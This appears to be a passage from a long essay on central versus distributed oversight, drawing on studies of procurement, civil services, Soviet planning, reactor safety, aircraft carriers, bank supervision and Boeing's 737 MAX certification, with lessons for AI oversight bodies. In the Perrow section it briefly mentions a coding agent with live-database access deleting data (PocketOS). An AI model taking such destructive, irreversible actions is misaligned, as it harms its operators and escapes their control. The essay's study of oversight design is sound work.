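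The model is an illustration, since McCaul leaves empirical tests for later work. It assumes that a report loses a fifth of its strength each time it is forwarded, and the nearest real equivalent is a regional office that shortens the report or decides that it is not urgent. A federation can also prevent overshooting without adding layers. In the model, revising limits less often allows a larger gain before the system becomes unstable, and if the central body responds to the average of its members' reports instead of a majority vote, the gain does not grow with the number of members. A federation that revised its limits once a year, using pooled figures, would therefore have less need of intermediate boards, and the Austrian inspector's report could go straight to the people who set the limits.

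## Central and distributed control in large organizations

Companies and governments had to choose between central and local decision-making long before anyone oversaw AI, and economists have measured some of the results. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that gave randomly chosen officials more authority. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran it with the provincial government and reported it in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021).

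### Procurement officers in Punjab

The experiment covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought routine supplies such as pens and paper for public offices. An auditor from the accountant general's office must normally approve purchases, and can ask for more documents or let the file wait. The researchers gave one group of officers more autonomy: cash they could spend without prior approval and a list of the only documents an auditor could lawfully require. A second group could earn bonuses for good value, a third had both the autonomy and the chance to earn bonuses, and a control group had neither.

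Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9%. Quality did not fall, which the researchers checked by recording each item's features and comparing similar items. The bonuses had little effect on average.

Both results depended on the auditor. Some auditors approved an unusually large share of purchases at the very end of the financial year, which Bandiera and colleagues took as a sign that they delayed approvals. Autonomy lowered prices mainly in the districts with these auditors, because officers gain little from bypassing an auditor who is prompt. Bonuses worked where auditors did not cause delays, since an officer whose purchases are held up can do little to earn one.

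Variety is a weak explanation for this result. A pen is much the same in every district, so the officers did not need many different responses. The same form of central approval also did little harm where the auditors were prompt. The auditors' incentives explain more, since an auditor could face blame for approving a bad purchase but lost nothing by delaying a good one. Limited capacity may also have contributed if some auditors were overloaded.

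The approvals also targeted theft, which may have been the smaller problem. In a 2009 study of Italian public bodies that bought standardized goods, Bandiera, Prat and Tommaso Valletti attributed 83% of the estimated waste to "passive" causes, such as poor skills or cumbersome rules, that did not benefit the decision-maker. Corruption and other self-serving waste made up the rest. If the same is true elsewhere, a check designed to stop theft can easily cost more than it saves.

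An experiment in Paraguay tested more directly whether people lower in an organization know something useful. The agriculture ministry was introducing phones that let supervisors see where its agents were when they were supposed to be visiting farmers. Before the phones were assigned at random, the researchers asked supervisors which agents should have priority. According to *Government Decentralization Under Changing State Capacity*, the supervisors did have valuable information, because they tended to choose agents who would respond more to monitoring. How much the ministry gained by letting them choose depended on how well it could predict the agents' responses itself, and on how many agents would receive phones, since there is no need to prioritize if every agent gets one.

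More autonomy can also change what an organization tries to achieve. Kala (2024), in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, studied a natural experiment in India where the government gave managers of some state-owned companies more power over strategic decisions. The companies' value added increased, but they paid less attention to things the government valued, such as housing for employees. Whether this was an improvement depends on which outcome one treats as the essential variable. The difference between the managers' priorities and the government's may be enough to explain the result, even if the managers had no greater variety of responses.

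### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Evidence from civil services covers more kinds of work, but the research designs are weaker. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, including roads, training courses and many boreholes. Independent engineers and members of civil society had visited the sites and judged how much of each project existed. They found no sign of 38% of the projects, and only 31% were fully complete. Interviewers then asked senior managers at the 63 responsible organizations how they managed their staff.

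Many organizations did the same kind of work (18 of them built boreholes, for example), so Rasul and Rogger could compare similar projects across organizations without confusing differences in management with differences in the difficulty of the work. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017), in *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness*, repeated the analysis with 3,628 projects at 31 organizations in Ghana. The table shows how the likelihood of starting or finishing a project changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each management style.

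| Management style and outcome | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy, project started | +15% | +20% |
| More autonomy, project finished | +16% | +27% |
| More incentives and monitoring, project started | −16% | −8% |
| More incentives and monitoring, project finished | −10% | −12% |

The agreement between the findings in the two countries is impressive because the researchers measured both management and results differently in Ghana. No engineers visited the sites there, so the team scored the organizations' own progress reports. It checked 14% of the projects against outside audits, which supported 94% of the scores. But the findings were weaker when junior staff, rather than their superiors, described the management.

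These correlations could arise partly because a team's performance affects how it is managed. A manager may trust a team that already does well and watch one that keeps failing. This is hard to rule out in Nigeria because the interviews took place in 2010, while the projects dated from 2006 and 2007. The autonomy score also combines questions about flexibility with questions about whether staff understood their roles, so a clear explanation from headquarters could raise the score without giving staff more authority to make decisions.

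Variety may explain part of the pattern. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (Rasul et al., 2020) reports that incentives and monitoring had a less negative association with completion when the task was clearer in advance. Managers can write a good rule for a clear task because they know most of what can happen. But an incentive to game the measures would produce a similar pattern, because a vague task gives staff more ways to satisfy the monitor without doing the work. In both countries, the association between monitoring and unfinished projects was stronger where civil servants had served longer, which Rasul and colleagues consider consistent with people learning to game the measures.

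### Firms in the Great Recession

In 1921, executives at DuPont, the American chemicals company, disagreed about how to survive a slump. One wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis, while another wanted to let each part of the business adapt to its own conditions. DuPont eventually gave the heads of its industrial departments authority over their own operations, subject only to an executive committee.

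*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examined the same choice among manufacturers in the recession that began in 2008. The first sample was medium-sized firms in ten rich countries. In 2006, interviewers had asked plant managers at these firms how much they could invest, whom they could hire, and whether they could introduce or market products without approval from headquarters. The second sample, of about 8,800 American plants, came from a Census Bureau survey in which managers answered similar questions about 2005 from memory.

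A simple model describes what is at stake for headquarters. A plant manager knows more about the plant but may have different interests. Headquarters can overrule the manager, but only if it can tell from the plant's results that the manager chose badly:

Gain from centralizing = P(1 − α)k − C

P is the probability that headquarters can tell which option is most profitable, and α is the probability that the manager's favourite option is the most profitable. The company loses k if the manager chooses a less profitable option. Watching the plant costs C. With P = 0.5, α = 0.6, k = 100 and C = 10, centralizing gains the company 10 on average. If turbulence makes results so hard to interpret that P falls to 0.2, centralizing loses 2. But a crisis may also sharpen conflicts, as when a manager refuses to lay off staff, and if k rises to 150, centralizing gains 2. The model therefore cannot predict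 whether centralized or decentralized firms will do better in a recession.

In the ten countries, firms in industries where exports fell lost 8.2% of their sales a year if they were decentralized and 11.8% if they were centralized. In other industries, there was almost no difference. The American plants showed a similar pattern, with decentralized plants ahead by about 3.5 percentage points. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the crisis, and the gap closed after about five years.

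Firms chose their own structures, so the decentralized ones may have differed in other ways. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for many firm and industry characteristics, and when they compared American plants owned by the same company. It also helps the comparison that companies reorganize slowly, so most entered the crisis with a structure they had chosen for calmer times.

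To find out why decentralization helped, Aghion and colleagues measured product churn, the number of products a plant adds or drops between two censuses divided by the average number it makes. A plant that makes ten products, drops three and adds five ends up with twelve, so its churn is 8/11, or about 0.73. Decentralization helped more in industries where churn had risen. After the researchers accounted for churn, the separate effect of falling exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. They found a broadly similar result using share-price volatility.

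This supports the variety explanation, since plants with many new and discontinued products face conditions that last year's instructions do not cover. Speed and local skill probably mattered too, because a manager who can change a price today may do better than a headquarters that would make the same change a month later.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007) argued in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* that headquarters can learn from other companies' experience, but that this is less useful where companies in an industry differ widely. They predicted that firms in more varied industries would decentralize more, and their data on French and British firms in the 1990s fitted this prediction. The finding does not show how well decentralization worked for those firms.

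In all these companies, headquarters could take back the authority it had given its plants. The studies are therefore more direct evidence for delegating decisions within one organization than for having independent overseers. They also give no general reason to decentralize, because Aghion and colleagues expect centralized firms to do better in many settings.

### Soviet material balances

The Soviet Union tried to control more from one centre than any company ever has. Its state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a balance for each major product. The balance listed the product's planned sources, such as factories, imports and stocks, on one side and its planned users on the other, and the two totals had to match.

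Changing one balance upset the others. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and that mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in equipment. If planners want another 100 tonnes of steel for railways, the steelworks need 100 more tonnes of coal, so the mines need 10 more tonnes of steel, which takes 10 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The total increase needed is about 111 tonnes of each, so a plan that added only 100 tonnes of each would fall 10% short of it.

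For a whole economy, the calculation is:

x = Ax + d

Here x lists the output of every product, d lists what final users should receive, and A records how much of each product it takes to make every other one. Solving for x accounts for all the rounds at once. Planners working mostly by hand, with thousands of products, could do only a few rounds. The economist Herbert Levine described in 1959 how they avoided starting new ones. When a product was scarce, they often told factories to use less of it per unit of output, whether or not the factories could, instead of ordering more. They also protected priority users such as the armed forces and let the shortages fall on others.

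Much of the plan repeated the previous year's figures with a small increase. This reduced the planners' work for the same reason that repetition helps the designer of Ashby's water bath, but it also preserved old mistakes.

Soviet planners coped mainly by grouping products together. Alec Nove, an economic historian, cited an estimate that Soviet industry made about 12 million distinct products, while the plans dealt with about 48,000 groups, an average of 250 products each. Identifying one product out of 12 million takes 23.5 bits, and one group out of 48,000 takes 15.6, so aggregation left about 8 bits per product for somebody else to settle. A plan might specify how many shoes a factory had to make but not which sizes people needed.

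Factories settled these details in whatever way made the target easiest to reach. They made sheet glass too thick when planners measured it in tonnes and too thin when planners measured it in square metres. They also employed unofficial agents, called *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who travelled the country to obtain missing supplies through favours and exchanges. The central plan looked more capable than it was because thousands of people were unofficially making up for its failures.

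Soviet planning is the historical case that best fits the law of requisite variety. Gosplan's limited capacity explains the detail missing from its plans, but not everything that went wrong. Managers who exceeded their targets one year could expect higher ones the next, so they hid what their factories could produce. Gosplan would have received false figures even if it had had time to read many more. Computers might have helped with the equations, but a 1960s plan for a national computer network ran into rivalry between the ministries and agencies that would have had to share it.

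In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev tried to solve the problem by dividing the controller. His government abolished most of the industrial ministries in Moscow and gave their work to about 105 regional economic councils. The councils knew more about local factories, but many supplied their own regions first and neglected deliveries to others. Khrushchev's successors restored the ministries in 1965. Politics influenced both decisions, as the reform had weakened Khrushchev's rivals in Moscow. Still, the episode shows that smaller controllers can do badly when most problems involve more than one controller's region.

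Central command was more effective when a few aims mattered much more than the rest. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet government moved more than 1,500 large factories eastwards within months. In terms of the multi-scale law, this was a large-scale task that needed relatively little variety at the top, because the centre could decide which factories to move and leave each workforce to dismantle its own machines. The threat of conquest and the state's power to coerce people also helped, for reasons unrelated to variety.

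### Project Cybersyn

Chile's Project Cybersyn was an attempt to manage a socialist economy without a Soviet-style plan. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official in Salvador Allende's government, invited Stafford Beer to help run the many companies the state was taking over. Beer based the design on the viable system model.

The team built a telex network that linked factories to Santiago, and statistical software that looked for unusual changes in daily production figures. It also worked on an economic simulator and an operations room. If the software detected a problem, the factory was supposed to have time to solve it before the next level up was notified. Beer intended this delay to protect the factory's autonomy.

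In October 1972, truck owners opposed to the government went on strike, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks they could still use. According to Eden Medina's history, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The government could use only a few hundred trucks but kept essential supplies moving. Beer later wrote that a senior minister had credited the cybernetic tools with saving the government.

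That may be true of the telex machines, but they were the least novel part of the project. The software and the operations room contributed little or nothing to the response, and the room never went into regular use. The telex network increased the capacity of the channel between the centre and the provinces, which fits Ashby's theory. Political loyalty also explains the result, because the messages would have been useless without drivers and factory workers who wanted to defeat the strike.

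By May 1973, the system covered about a quarter of the state's companies to some degree. A military coup ended the project that September. Production figures from those years cannot show what the project achieved, because Chile also had high inflation, political conflict and foreign economic pressure, and there was no similar economy without the project to compare it with. The dispute between critics, who saw the project as a tool for central control, and supporters, who saw it as a way to make factories more independent, is therefore mainly about its design.

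### The US Navy's reactor programme

Central control has a much longer record of success in the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982, and its first submarine, the *Nautilus*, first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The Navy reports that its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident.

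A single headquarters is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. It approves the equipment, writes the operating rules and sets the training. Rickover personally interviewed officers who wanted to join, and commanders of nuclear ships reported problems directly to him. Headquarters also kept its own representatives in shipyards and laboratories so that it did not have to rely on what contractors told it. These representatives resembled Beer's audit channel, except that they were permanent.

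The programme fits the law of requisite variety because it keeps variety low. Nearly all its reactors are pressurized-water reactors of one basic type, and their operators learn the same procedures, so headquarters can often learn something about the other ships from a fault on one. The crews, not headquarters in Washington, run the reactors, and each crew has to recognise and respond to faults itself, often while the submarine is out of contact.

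Skill, money and continuity also explain the record. The Navy could select its operators, train them for more than a year and remove those who performed badly, and Rickover held the post for more than three decades. A strict central hierarchy can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet navy had one too and still had several serious reactor accidents, including one on the submarine *K-19* in 1961 and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people.

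The loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, with all 129 people on board, shows the danger of choosing the wrong essential variable. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the reactor had then shut down. A shutdown protects a reactor, but it left the submarine without the power it needed to surface. The programme later changed its procedures so crews could restore power faster.

An AI oversight body rarely has comparable control over what it supervises. A national authority does not design the models, train the people who use them or decide which organizations may have them. An AI laboratory's monitoring team comes closer, because the laboratory controls its own agents, but the team must handle frequent new models and far more varied tasks.

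### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that neither central nor local control would work for some technologies. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators reduced the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

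Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if parts affect one another in expected and visible sequences, and complex if small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. A system is tightly coupled if one step quickly forces the next, with little slack and few substitutes, and loosely coupled if people can pause, change the order of steps or use a substitute.

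| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Most manufacturing: central or local control can work | Dams: central control |
| **Complex** | Universities: local control | Nuclear power plants: need both |

Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to discuss what to do, and everyone has to carry out a response planned in advance. But no plan covers complex interactions, so control has to be local, with the people closest to the problem free to investigate and improvise. A nuclear plant has both, so its operators would have to follow instructions without question and also depart from them when they were wrong. Perrow concluded that no organization could do both reliably, and that societies should give up nuclear power.

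Variety explains only half of the dilemma. Complex systems can produce many more disturbances than their designers listed. Tight coupling, which can exist even in a system with few kinds of failure, limits how long the controller has to respond and lets one failure spread. A coding agent with access to a live database has both properties, since it can combine commands in unexpected ways and delete everything in seconds. Backups and limits, which would have helped PocketOS, loosen the coupling without requiring a choice between central and local control.

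Perrow admitted that he placed systems in the table by judgment. This makes the theory difficult to test, because after an accident almost any system can look more complex and tightly coupled than it did before. The accident at Three Mile Island also had simpler causes. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, but a warning about it did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Better communication between plants might have prevented the accident without changing who had authority in the control room.

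### Authority on aircraft carriers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organizations that seemed to manage such systems safely. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Accidents there are rare, even though aircraft land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people, many of them very young and new to the job.

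The researchers found that the crew's structure of authority changes with the situation. In routine work, orders pass down the ranks as in any military unit. When many aircraft are taking off and landing, people defer to whoever has the relevant knowledge, even if junior. In certain emergencies, the crew switches to roles that everyone has rehearsed. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can stop flight operations at once without asking a superior.

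In an often-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony.

This answers part of Perrow's argument, since one organization can use central and local control at different times. Moving authority also fits the law of requisite variety. A carrier with one commander and thousands of observers has far more capacity to respond if any observer can trigger a response than if every warning must go through the commander. The sailor's response can be simple because stopping everything is safe in many different emergencies. Officers make most of the decisions about what to do next, which require much more knowledge.

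Besides variety, the crew's success depends on constant training, on several people checking the same operation, and on everyone aboard sharing the danger. The commendation also gave other sailors a reason to report their own mistakes. If a company let any engineer halt an AI agent but blamed those who halted it unnecessarily, engineers would have the same formal authority but would probably use it much less.

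Critics also doubt that carriers are a fair test of Perrow's theory. The *Carl Vinson* could send its aircraft elsewhere and stop work, so its operations were less tightly coupled than those of a reactor, which continues to produce heat after a shutdown. In 2009 Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the studies had described mostly linear systems that people understood well. The Berkeley researchers had also chosen organizations with good records and had not compared them with similar organizations that had failed, so they could not show which practices produced those records.

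Scott Sagan, a political scientist, looked for failures in the command of American nuclear weapons, another organization that appeared highly reliable. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

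The officer's action supports the Berkeley researchers, because someone on the spot had better information than the alarm system provided. But the alarms were meant to make the forces safer, and connecting the bases had allowed a harmless event at one to cause danger at another. Sagan also found that military organizations often hid or reinterpreted near misses to avoid blame. This kept others from learning about them, and authority cannot move to the person with the best knowledge if that person has a reason to keep quiet.

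## Single and divided supervisors in banking, aviation and data protection

Banks, aircraft makers and technology companies have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, and public supervisors have to find those mistakes from outside. These supervisors are the closest parallel to an AI oversight body, because each watches many firms that differ from one another and know their own business better than the supervisor does. Official inquiries have examined the supervisors' failures in detail, often with access to internal files.

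A supervisor may fail because it lacks capacity, will or a mandate. It lacks capacity when it has too few people, or people with the wrong skills, to notice a problem or work out a response. It lacks will when it knows of the problem and has the power to act but does not. It lacks a mandate when the law gives the power to someone else or to nobody. The law of requisite variety applies most directly to capacity.

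### The UK's Financial Services Authority

From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised nearly the whole British financial industry, from global banks to mortgage brokers. It handled both prudential supervision, checking that firms could survive losses and pay their debts on time, and conduct supervision, checking that they treated customers fairly.

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), one of the largest firms supervised by the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), ran out of funding in October 2008, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion into it. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) reports that the bank's supervision team amounted to four and a half people in October 2007, down from seven in early 2005. RBS had 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries, so there was one supervisor for about every 50,000 employees. A single team member covered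 investment banking at both RBS and its rival Barclays. By June 2011 the team had 23 people.

The FSA's apparent lack of capacity reflected a staffing level that its leaders had chosen. In 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to assure Prime Minister Tony Blair that supervision was not heavy-handed, and mentioned that only six people supervised HSBC. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics the board discussed concerned the soundness of banks. The FSA also gave RBS a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision in return for cooperation and good controls.

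More people doing the same work might have made little difference. A separate department checked the figures for banks' capital (which absorbs losses) and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash), and told the supervisors only about breaches. The FSA's review team found that RBS had not breached the minimum capital rule, so the department had no capital breach to report. The rule was too weak. Under the stricter definitions that supervisors adopted after the crisis, RBS's main capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2%, less than half the new minimum of 4.5%.

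The supervisors also held 511 meetings with RBS in less than four years, more than the average for the largest British banks. But the FSA shared a belief, common among economists and central bankers, that new financial products had spread risk widely and made banks safer. This was a failure of understanding, separate from any lack of staff or courage, and in Conant and Ashby's terms it meant that the controller had a poor model of the system.

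The earlier failure of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in September 2007, had more to do with careless supervision. The FSA passed the bank between three departments and held only eight regular supervisory meetings with it in more than two and a half years. According to the Birmingham Post, no head of department had met the bank since January 2005. Even so, MPA's *Financial services regulator admits Rock failings* reports that the FSA's board saw no evidence that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome. The board also reaffirmed its general philosophy of supervision in a statement published by Mondo Visione, seven months before RBS failed.

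The FSA blamed part of its approach on politicians, who had wanted a "light touch" to keep London competitive. This explanation was convenient for an agency reporting on itself, although outside advisers reviewed the work. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) found the account plausible but argued that the FSA was independent and "did not need permission from politicians" to regulate properly. On this view, the FSA lacked the will to do so as well as the understanding.

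The FSA's mandate also had gaps. RBS did not need the FSA's approval to buy much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, a takeover that badly weakened RBS. No one had a clear duty to act on risks to the whole financial system, either. In *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that the Bank of England had analysed such risks without acting on them, while the FSA had concentrated on individual firms. A deputy governor of the Bank called this gap between the two authorities "underlap", and it arose even though the UK had a single financial supervisor.

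In 2013 the government split the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, took over the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over the treatment of customers. The main reason was that work on customer complaints tends to crowd out work on soundness in good times, when complaints arrive every day and a bank failure seems remote. An AI oversight body that handled both everyday complaints and rare disasters could have the same problem. Turner also gave an argument against a split, which is that aggressive lending can harm borrowers and endanger the bank at once, and a combined supervisor can more easily see the connection.

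### Divided supervision in the United States

Supervision of American banks and credit unions was divided before 2008. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee's report, five federal agencies oversaw about 8,800 banks and thrifts (savings banks that mostly make home loans) and 8,700 credit unions at the end of 2005. States also had their own bank supervisors.

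A bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that this had become "a race to the weakest supervisor". Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007. The OTS depended on fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a financial reason to keep them content.

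Washington Mutual, a thrift with assets of about $300 billion, shows that a second supervisor can add little if it depends on the first. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports that the bank's fees were a significant part of the agency's budget. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its affiliate Long Beach, a subprime lender, between 2004 and 2008. Yet the OTS rated the bank satisfactory until 2008 and never took formal enforcement action.

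The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits, also saw the danger. But it needed the OTS's permission to examine the bank on site, and the OTS could refuse unless the FDIC showed that the risk was high. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) calls this logic "circular", because the FDIC needed access to find out how high the risk was. The FDIC had enforcement powers but thought the procedure for using them too burdensome. The two agencies settled a dispute over the bank's rating seven days before the bank failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* notes that the inspectors general criticised both agencies but blamed the OTS more.

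Suppose two supervisors each have an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous bank, independently of each other. If either can investigate and act alone, they will miss 4% of dangerous banks. If the second can investigate only after the first has recognised the danger, they will miss 20%, the same as one supervisor working alone.

### An experiment with two sets of examiners

Supervisors are usually hard to compare because banks choose between them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing state and federal examiners' ratings of the same banks. Since the 1990s, American law had made the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at intervals of 12 or 18 months. Neither timed its examinations according to a bank's condition, so differences between their ratings should mostly reflect the examiners. According to American Banker's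 *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, while state examiners raised them more often. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios. Banks failed at higher rates in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, which suggests that the stricter ratings were often more accurate.

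The experiment also distinguishes examiners' ability to be strict from their willingness better than most inquiries do. State examiners were more lenient partly because they had less money and expertise. But local unemployment had the largest effect, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to concern for the local economy. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Better local knowledge could still have helped state examiners, but they also had a stronger interest in keeping the bank lending. The rotation also weakened the federal examiners' influence, since supervision had been stricter when both sets of examiners reviewed a bank in every period.

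CSBS (2018), the association of state bank supervisors, rejects these conclusions and points out that Washington Mutual was federally chartered. This is a fair reply because a study of smaller banks cannot show that federal agencies were strict with the largest ones. The evidence from Washington Mutual suggests that a federal agency can become as attached to one large bank as a state can to its local lenders.

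The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed much of what went wrong in the United States on a lack of will, holding that supervisors had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. Only the six Democrats among the commission's ten members endorsed its report (Insurance Journal, 2011). According to RTTNews, dissenters objected that the majority had largely ignored the global nature of the crisis. Britain's experience partly supports the dissenters, since a very different supervisory structure also failed there.

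Some American supervisory failures occurred because regulators lacked legal authority. In 2000 Congress largely barred them from overseeing privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a mortgage. The Volcker Alliance's *Reshaping the Financial Regulatory System* describes gaps in the rules for mortgages, short-term funding and derivatives under a fragmented system. Hiring more staff would not have given any one agency authority over these markets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and brought many derivatives under regulation, but left several bank supervisors in place.

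### Comparisons between countries

Turner compared how many supervisors large banks had in different countries. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank, and other federal agencies added their own. Even after the FSA's planned expansion, a major British bank would have a team of 10 to 20, with nobody permanently on site. Yet Citibank's parent company needed a government rescue in 2008, while Canada, which like Britain had few supervisors per bank, came through the crisis relatively well.

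*The Turner Review* concludes that success was unrelated to either the style of supervision or how countries divided it. Its comparison covered only a few countries. Turner counted Spain among the successes in 2009, but in 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue its banks.

Larger studies also do not clearly show whether a single supervisor or several work better. In 2003 James Barth and three co-authors compared more than 2,300 banks in 55 countries and found that the structure of supervision affected their profitability weakly, if at all. Martin Čihák and Richard Podpiera of the International Monetary Fund reported in 2006 that countries with one supervisor for banking, insurance and securities tended to meet international standards better and more consistently, but did not employ significantly fewer supervisory staff. Donato Masciandaro, Rosaria Vega Pansini and Marc Quintyn later found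 that countries with more unified supervision were less resilient in the crisis of 2008–09.

These results can all be correct, because the studies measured different things. Meeting a standard on paper didn't protect a country if the standard was weak, as the capital rules were. Countries with large financial industries may also have been more likely to unify their supervisors and more exposed to the crisis. The studies give little support to the general claim that one supervisor is better or worse than several.

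### Central and national supervisors in the euro area

The euro area has divided bank supervision differently since November 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises about 115 of the most significant banks, which hold more than four-fifths of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks under common rules. A bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, but it can also qualify because of its importance to one country or its cross-border business.

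For each significant bank, ECB and national staff work in a joint team under an ECB coordinator. National supervisors are voting members of the board that prepares the ECB's decisions. The ECB can take over direct supervision of a smaller bank if it thinks this is necessary to keep standards consistently high. In a case brought by a German state-owned bank, the European courts held that when national authorities supervise smaller banks, they are carrying out the ECB's own responsibility in a decentralized way. In law the arrangement is therefore closer to delegated than to federated oversight, although national authorities have a strong influence on the ECB's decisions.

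In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig compared central and local supervision by studying firms that borrowed both from banks that had moved to ECB supervision and from banks still under national supervisors. For loans to the same firm, the banks under the ECB had to hold more capital. National supervisors had treated larger banks more favourably, and the ECB removed much of this bias.

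Central supervision also had drawbacks. The banks' own estimates of risk became less informative, perhaps because standard treatment removed some useful local detail, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks under national supervisors. These findings are the clearest evidence from banking of the trade-off that Hayek's argument suggests, in which the ECB gained independence from local interests but lost some local knowledge. A central supervisor may also lack the will to act. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had not increased pressure enough on banks with high credit risk and persistently weak controls.

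### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new type of aircraft is safe, which takes far more engineers than it employs. It therefore lets selected employees of manufacturers do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA has delegated work this way for decades, but the arrangement at Boeing changed in 2009, when the company joined a newer programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Previously the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who answered to it on certification matters. Under the new programme it authorized a unit within the company, and Boeing chose and managed the unit's members.

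Delegation adds a great deal of capacity. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 in Boeing's unit for this work, or one official for every 33.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing, and many FAA officials did not know how much the software had changed.

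An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found that the FAA's Boeing office had too few experienced engineers, and it saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. The House transportation committee was harsher in September 2020, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight". It cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents who did FAA work said they had perceived undue pressure.

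Another committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because delegation can be necessary and usually safe but still fail when the company has a strong interest in a particular answer. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training for pilots, so it had a reason to play down MCAS. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

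The 1,500 employees therefore increased the FAA's capacity for review without adding an equal number of independent judgments. If a manager's wishes affect them all, their errors will coincide, as those of similar AI models do. The FAA could not rely on them to report what their employer wanted to leave out.

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA knew of the danger and had the power to ground the aircraft, but it misjudged how long the reminder would prevent another crash.

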